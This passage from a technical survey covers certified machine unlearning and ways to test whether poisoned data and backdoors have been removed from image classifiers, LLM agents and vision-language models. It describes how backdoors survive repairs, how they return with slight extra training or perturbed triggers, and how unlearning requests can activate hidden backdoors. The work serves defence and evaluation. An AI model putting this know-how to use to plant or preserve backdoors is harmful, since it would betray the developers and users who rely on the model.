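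Koloskova and colleagues also tested a larger image network. They kept its feature layers, which had been trained on public images, and applied unlearning only to a small three-layer network on top. On CIFAR-10, gradient clipping reached 85% accuracy in 9 passes, 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it took 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining. A network trained with DP-SGD never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50 and a forget set of only 0.5% of the data. The certificate covers the whole network only because the feature layers were not trained on the forget set. If their training data had included the poison, unlearning the top layers would not remove its effect on the feature layers.

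Accuracy was almost the same at ε = 10 as at ε = 1, so a defender gains little by accepting the weaker guarantee at ε = 10. Accuracy was clearly worse at ε = 0.1.

### Why accuracy collapses in larger networks

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the gradient-clipping method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% when the noisy phase began, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

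The main reason is the number of weights. As in DP-SGD, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of that number, while the length of the clipped gradient never exceeds C₁, however large the network is. Dolgova and Stich also prove that, with this method of proof, the noise per step can't fall below a certain level no matter how many steps the defender takes. A different proof might need less noise.

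They raise a more basic objection to certificates that hold for any starting model. Suppose that the noisy repair turns a trained model into a good one in far fewer steps than training from scratch would take. The certificate also covers a start from random weights, so it implies that

Pr[bad result from a random start] ≤ e^ε × Pr[bad result from the trained model] + 2δ

If the repair fails 5% of the time from the trained model, it fails at most about 14% of the time from random weights at ε = 1. Running the repair from random weights would then be a faster way to train from scratch, which contradicts the assumption that training from scratch takes longer. A certificate of this kind therefore can't guarantee both good accuracy and a large saving, assuming that allowing a slightly higher failure rate doesn't make training from scratch much quicker. This limit is consistent with the modest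 savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured.

### Adding noise to one part of the network at a time

Dolgova and Stich propose two changes. They divide the space of weights into k blocks, which in their experiments are random directions within each layer. The defender takes T noisy steps in one block while the others stay fixed, then moves to the next, and finally fine-tunes all the weights without noise. They prove that the parts of the privacy budget used by each block add up to the same overall guarantee.

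The noise in each direction is as strong as before, but each step disturbs only 1/k of the directions and leaves the rest unchanged. With ten blocks, the noise vector in one step is about a third as long. The number of noisy steps rises from T to kT, but this adds little time because the final fine-tuning takes longer than the noisy steps.

Dolgova and Stich also replace the limit C₀. The original proof allows for any two models within that limit, but the model trained on all the data and the one trained on the retain set are usually much closer than that. Dolgova and Stich calibrate the noise to the distance between those two models. This avoids their own objection, because the guarantee no longer covers a random start.

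In their comparison, the standard and block-wise methods both used this calibration. After a random 10% of the data was deleted, the block-wise method lost less accuracy during the noisy phase and recovered better. At the strictest settings on MNIST, the standard method never recovered. The block-wise method gave similar results with two, four and ten blocks.

They also deleted a whole class of CIFAR-10 images. The block-wise method took 0.85 minutes and reached 83.37% test accuracy, while retraining took 46.37 minutes and reached 86.14%. The repaired model no longer classified any of the deleted images correctly, whereas a model given plain fine-tuning still classified 52.57% of them correctly.

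These savings depend on the distance between the two models, which a defender can't know without training the second one. Dolgova and Stich estimated it from ten pairs of training runs, with and without a set of deleted images, and chose a cautious value. If the estimate later proves too low, the defender can calculate a weaker guarantee without repeating the repair.

Poison makes this estimate less reliable. An attacker chooses examples that move the weights in a particular direction, so removing them could change the model more than removing a random 10% would. Dolgova and Stich advise measuring again when the kind of deletion changes. For poison, this would mean training models with and without the poisoned examples, but the model trained without them is already the clean replacement the defender wanted.

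### What the certificate covers in a poisoned model

The proof guarantees that the poison is removed only if the forget set contains every poisoned example, because any left in the retain set affect both the reference model and the repaired one. If the reference model has the backdoor, a repaired model with the same backdoor satisfies the definition.

A partial list can be enough if the remaining poison is too weak to work by itself. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. A defender who found 150 of the 250 would leave 100 behind, and the reference model would probably be free of the backdoor. But to rely on this, the defender would have to know how many documents the attacker planted and how many are needed to plant a backdoor.

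The standard guarantee assumes that the forget set is chosen independently of the model, so it doesn't strictly apply when the defender uses the poisoned model to search for poison. Chourasia and Shah show that when deletions depend on the model, the updated model can reveal information about a deleted record even if it matches a retrained one. In their example, the model is the sum of the records. If the sum is negative, all negative records are deleted; otherwise, all the others are. From the records −2, −1 and 2, the sum is −1, and 2 remains. From −2, 1 and 2, the sum is 1, and −2 remains. The new sum therefore reveals whether the original data contained −1 or 1, although that record has been deleted and retraining would give the same sum.

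The original certificate could in principle still help in situation (b), where the defender has a clean set but no list of the poisoned examples. The defender would treat all the original training data as the forget set and run the noisy steps on the clean set, since the proof with the limit C₀ allows any starting model. But by Dolgova and Stich's argument, the resulting model could hardly be better than one trained from scratch on the clean set for the same time.

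Attackers can also exploit certified unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) describes training data designed to trigger full retraining when a developer removes it. The attack works against methods that make small corrections and retrain once the accumulated error becomes too large. Noisy fine-tuning with a fixed number of steps has no such trigger, but a defender who chose another certified method could end up doing the full retraining they had hoped to avoid.

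A certificate also gives weaker protection against relearning as ε grows. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, study whether small changes to the weights can bring back what a model has unlearned. They prove that a limit on this recovery for one model also holds for a statistically similar model with probability at least e^(−ε) × (p − δ), where p is the probability that the weights lie within a chosen distance of the first model's. This guaranteed probability is at most 37% at ε = 1 and 5% at ε = 3.

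No one appears to have published a test of certified noisy fine-tuning on a poisoned model. Koloskova and colleagues deleted random images, and Dolgova and Stich deleted random images or whole classes, none of them planted by an attacker. The review by Zhang, Xia and colleagues includes tests on models trained with images altered to lower accuracy, but these tests cover only uncertified methods, including plain fine-tuning. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested noisy gradient descent on poisoned models, but without the clipping and noise levels that a proof requires, and it did not reliably remove the poison. Their result doesn't contradict the theorems, but it means that a defender can't expect a small amount of noise to work where the proof requires a large amount.

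## Checking whether the poison is gone

After a repair, the defender must decide whether the model is safe to release. Missing a failed repair can cost more than a new training run, so the decision needs evidence about the attack itself. The easiest test provides hardly any such evidence. The table lists the usual checks in the order a defender would normally run them.

| Check | What the defender needs | What it can miss |
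|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean data | Ordinary test examples | Almost any backdoor or targeted poison |
| Attack success rate | The trigger or the target | Other triggers and targets, and behaviour that a little more training would bring back |
| Comparison with a model trained without the poison | A second trained model | Differences on untested inputs, and poison that both models learned |
| Audit of residual influence | The forget set and many repeated runs | Influence too weak for the auditor to detect |

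### Accuracy on clean data

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) planted four different backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the classifiers averaged 94.57% accuracy on clean images and an attack success rate of 99.09%. A repair that used the real trigger reduced attack success to 1.34%, but it also reduced accuracy to 93.52%, so the backdoored models would look better if judged by accuracy alone.

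Clean test images don't contain the trigger and probably don't include the target of a targeted attack. Even if one target were among 10,000 test images, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Clean accuracy shows whether the repair has damaged the model, but the average can hide damage to one class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which removing a backdoor particularly reduced accuracy on the class the attacker had targeted. Recovered accuracy also doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), fine-tuning quickly restored clean accuracy in several classifiers while a backdoor planted directly in their weights kept working.

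### No successes in 300 tests

A defender who knows the trigger can add it to fresh inputs and count how often the attack works. Suppose it never works in n independent tests. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the attack fails in all of 300 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no successes. A single success in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

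An attack success rate of 1% may still be too high. An attacker who can try 100 different triggered inputs would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation assumes that the test inputs are independent and resemble the ones the attacker will use. Three hundred video frames of the same stop sign are closer to one independent test than to 300. The limit also applies only to the trigger tested. A test with a yellow square doesn't show how the model responds to a flower sticker, and the result may not hold for a yellow square of another size.

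### One target, many repairs

Testing for an attack on a single target requires a different sample. Suppose the attacker wanted the model to classify one photograph of a fish as a dog. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer each time it receives that photograph, so 300 queries provide no more information than one.

The defender can check whether one repaired model still makes the mistake with a single query. To estimate how reliably the repair method removes the mistake, the defender has to repeat the repair from the same poisoned weights, with new random batches, and query the target after each run. The formula still applies, with n as the number of repair runs. The last column assumes that each repair takes 10% of the computation of a full training run.

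| Repair runs, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate | Cost in full training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 26% | 1 |
| 59 | 5% | 5.9 |
| 300 | 1% | 30 |

Ten successful repairs take as much compute as training a new model and are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. They also cover only one poisoned model and one target. To find out whether the method works against this type of attack in general, the defender has to repeat the poisoning too.

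### Unknown triggers and targets

Most defenders don't know the trigger, and they can't try every possibility. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Search methods such as the one by Zhao and colleagues narrow the possibilities, but only for triggers of a certain form.

An unknown target is at least as hard to find. A classifier with 94% accuracy makes 600 mistakes on 10,000 test images, and a planted mistake looks like any other. The target may also be a photograph that only the attacker has.

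### Rehearsing the repair with a known poison

The defender can instead test the repair on a substitute poison whose trigger or target they know.

1. The defender copies the suspect model and chooses a trigger and a behaviour that resemble the suspected attack.
2. The defender trains the copy on poisoned examples until the new backdoor works reliably.
3. The defender runs the planned repair on the copy, with the same clean set, learning rate and number of steps, and without using any knowledge of the new trigger.
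4. The defender measures the new backdoor's success rate on fresh inputs, then repeats the rehearsal with other triggers and random seeds.

If the planted backdoor survives, the defender knows that the repair is too weak and can try stronger settings.

A successful rehearsal is weaker evidence. The rehearsal's backdoor is the last thing the copy learned, while the attacker's may date from pretraining. The two triggers may also rely on different weights, and an attacker can look for a trigger that is especially hard to remove. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the result of a repair depended on the attack and the clean set. A defender can use the same clean set in the rehearsal as in the real repair but can't reproduce an unknown attack.

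Results can differ greatly even for the same type of attack. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers that had a BadNets backdoor. Fine-tuning reduced attack success to 5% or less in all 11 classifiers built with BackdoorBench, a standard toolkit for backdoor research, but in only one of the eight they built with their own code. The two set-ups used slightly different networks and poisoned different shares of the training data. A rehearsal in one set-up would have given the wrong answer for most models in the other.

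Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) come close to testing a rehearsal directly in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter agent that already had a backdoor, which represented the attacker's. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then removed it by training the agent to behave normally when that trigger appeared. They wanted to see whether the original backdoor would disappear too.

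Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger now caused the second backdoor's action. The removal step was then tested in 40 runs. The second backdoor's success rate fell to at most 2% in all of them, and the original's fell below 5% in 35. In the other five, a defender who measured only the known second backdoor would have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe.

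When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original trigger never produced its own action after the second backdoor was planted. A rehearsal should therefore include several types of trigger. The known backdoor was probably easier to remove in the experiments than it would be in a rehearsal, because the removal data contained its trigger.

The method failed more clearly on a model that retrieves documents for a search agent. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the association the defender planted worked in 100% of test cases before it was removed and in none afterwards, but the attacker's backdoor remained.

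### How planted behaviour can return

A repaired model with an attack success rate of zero can regain the backdoor if it is trained further. In the two-weight example, weight decay stops the backdoor once w₂ falls from 3 to about 0.98, just below w₁ at 0.995. Suppose the model then trains on a poisoned example, a fish with the trigger labelled "dog", at a learning rate of 0.01. One step raises w₂ to 1.00 and lowers w₁ to 0.97, so the backdoor works again. A model that starts with w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1 needs 17 such steps before the backdoor works.

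Min and colleagues found a similar difference in real networks. They trained repaired classifiers for five passes through 1,000 images, only a few of which were poisoned. Feature shift tuning had the lowest attack success rate of the three fine-tuning methods compared earlier, but after this training the rate returned to about 85% on average. For classifiers repaired with the pruning method ANP, it returned to about 82%. Classifiers that had never been poisoned hardly learned the backdoor from the same images.

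The exception was a repair that involved training the network on images with the attacker's real trigger and their correct labels. After this repair, the same extra training raised the average attack success rate only from 1.34% to 2.22%. The repair requires knowing the trigger, but it shows that a network can lose a backdoor without being trained from scratch.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues averaged the weights of the poisoned and repaired models in varying proportions. With the ordinary repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the poisoned model contributed more than half of the average, but with the repair that used the real trigger, it stayed low until that share passed 80%. The ordinary repairs had apparently stopped at the first weights where the attack failed, which were still close to weights where it worked.

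An attacker may be able to revive the backdoor without changing the model's weights. Min and colleagues trained a second network to make small changes to triggered images, altering each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. These changes raised the attack success rate on repaired models by 66 percentage points on average, but had little effect on unpoisoned ones. When changes designed for one repair method were used against others, the attack still worked 32.1% of the time on average. A defender who tests only the original trigger would miss this weakness.

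The proposed remedy, path-aware minimization, estimates the trigger, then computes each gradient at a point slightly closer to the poisoned weights, where the backdoor is stronger. This pushes the repaired model further from the poisoned weights. For the classifiers with 5% poison, attack success averaged 2.24% after the repair and 4.55% after the extra training on poisoned data. But the method depends on a good estimate of the trigger, and *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that this makes it less effective against attacks whose triggers are hard to reconstruct.

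Larger models have the same weakness. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate in a repaired 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The rate rose much more slowly after a repair that removed particular directions from the weights.

A defender can add this test to a rehearsal by training the repaired copy and an unpoisoned model on the same few poisoned examples. If the repaired copy learns the backdoor much faster than the unpoisoned model, the repair left some of the backdoor in place. Unlearning requests also need scrutiny, because *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) shows that an attacker can use them to activate a hidden backdoor.

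### Comparison with an unpoisoned model

Some effects of a repair are unrelated to the poison, and comparison with an unpoisoned model helps identify them. For each poisoned classifier, Xu, Xu and Zhu trained a second one with the same settings and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few for the attack to work. They then applied the same repair to both.

The twins, which had no backdoor, still had attack success rates of 0.6% to 4.5%, so a rate in this range after a repair does not necessarily mean that a backdoor has survived. Seven of the eight repairs tested on the BadNets attack also reduced the twins' accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, so a repair can damage a model even when there is no backdoor to remove.

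For another attack, called WaNet, fine-tuning and two related repairs raised the twins' accuracy by 1.84 points on average. The toolkit did not lower the learning rate during the original training, so the models still had room to improve. An increase in accuracy after a repair is therefore not evidence that the repair removed poison.

Two models can have similar accuracy but behave differently on individual examples. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes evaluations that compare a repaired model with a retrained one only on accuracy. The comparison should also include the models' outputs on each forget-set example and on any known triggers or targets.

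A developer could check the repair by comparing the repaired model with one trained without the known poison. The main obstacle is cost, and training a full-size model this way would make the repair unnecessary. The developer could compare smaller models instead, but backdoors may be more persistent in larger ones. The comparison also won't reveal hidden poison that both models have learned.

### An audit of what remains

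A defender who knows the forget set can audit the model for traces of it without knowing what behaviour the attacker wanted. Standard membership tests, which estimate whether an example was in the training data, often miss these traces.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) presents an audit that estimates a lower bound on an unlearning method's ε. Each run of the audit has four steps.

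1. The experimenter divides the candidate forget data into batches and selects half of them at random.
2. The experimenter trains a model on the retain set and the selected batches, then unlearns those batches.
3. The auditor receives the repaired model, the initial weights and the order of the training data, and guesses which batches were selected. Earlier runs with known answers provide the basis for the guesses.
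4. The experimenter counts the correct guesses.

Correct guesses beyond what chance would produce show that the method left a trace. Suppose the method satisfies ε-unlearning with δ = 0. The repaired models from any two selections are then each within ε of the same reference model, so they are within 2ε of each other. With six batches, there are 20 ways to select three, and the probability of guessing the whole selection correctly is at most

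e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

This is 5% at ε = 0 and 28% at ε = 1. If the auditor guesses correctly more often than a given ε allows, that ε is too small. The audit reports a lower bound on ε at 95% confidence.

The main tests used a small CIFAR-100 classifier with about 55% accuracy. The forget set was 10% of the training images, taken either at random or mostly from classes that did not appear in the retain set.

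| Method | Lower bound on ε, random forget set | Lower bound on ε, separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 |
| One-step correction based on the curvature of the loss | 142.5 | 10 |
| Model clipping, a certified method | about 0 | about 0 |

A guarantee with ε above 80 is too weak to be useful, so ordinary continued training on the retain set failed as certified unlearning. The proof for the one-step correction covers only convex losses, and the classifier's loss is not convex.

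Heuristic methods did not always produce high bounds. On a language model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the bound was 16.06 for fine-tuning but only 0.17 for raising the loss on the forget set.

More noise reduced the bound but also made the model less accurate. For the one-step correction, increasing the noise from 0.001 to 0.01 per weight lowered the bound from 142.5 to 0.20 and test accuracy from 51% to 19%.

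The forget sets contained ordinary data, not poison. A high bound means that a trace remains, but the trace may be too weak for an attack to work. The audit therefore doesn't measure how often a backdoor would survive.

### Why a lower bound of zero does not prove removal

The 300 trigger tests that the model passed give an upper limit on the trigger's success rate. A privacy audit gives a lower limit on ε, and since ε can't be negative, a lower limit of zero doesn't rule out any possible value of ε.

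The audit's design also limits how high the lower bound can be. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested model clipping with six batches and 100 runs. By their formula, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a lower bound of only about 3.2. They audited the heuristic methods on CIFAR-100 with 4,500 single images, which allowed far higher bounds.

Some of the gap between certified and heuristic methods may therefore come from how they were tested. When the method that raises the loss on the forget set was audited with single images, its bound reached 90. With nine batches of 500 images, its highest reported bound was 1.29. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used large batches for the certified methods because the noise hides the effect of small ones. Auditing the certified methods with single images would probably have found nothing either, but that would have shown only that this auditor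 couldn't detect a trace.

The audit's lower bound for model clipping was zero even when the target was ε = 100,000, which is too large for the certificate to give a meaningful guarantee. The noise may remove more than the proof can guarantee, or the auditor may be too weak to detect what remains. To investigate, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested simpler models with convex losses. When the certified ε was 5, the lower bounds ranged from 0.01 to 1.5, depending on the unlearning method and the auditor. One auditor they used for comparison would return zero after ten runs even if it made no mistakes, because ten runs are too few to rule out chance.

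Rewind-to-delete, another certified method, returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains on the retain set and adds noise at the end. Its proof requires each step to use the whole dataset, and under this condition the original classifier reached only about 4% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The method's low bounds may also reflect how little the original classifier had learned.

Koloskova and Koyejo also helped develop model clipping, so the method lacks a fully independent audit. A stronger audit could raise the lower bound on ε, but only a proof can give an upper bound.
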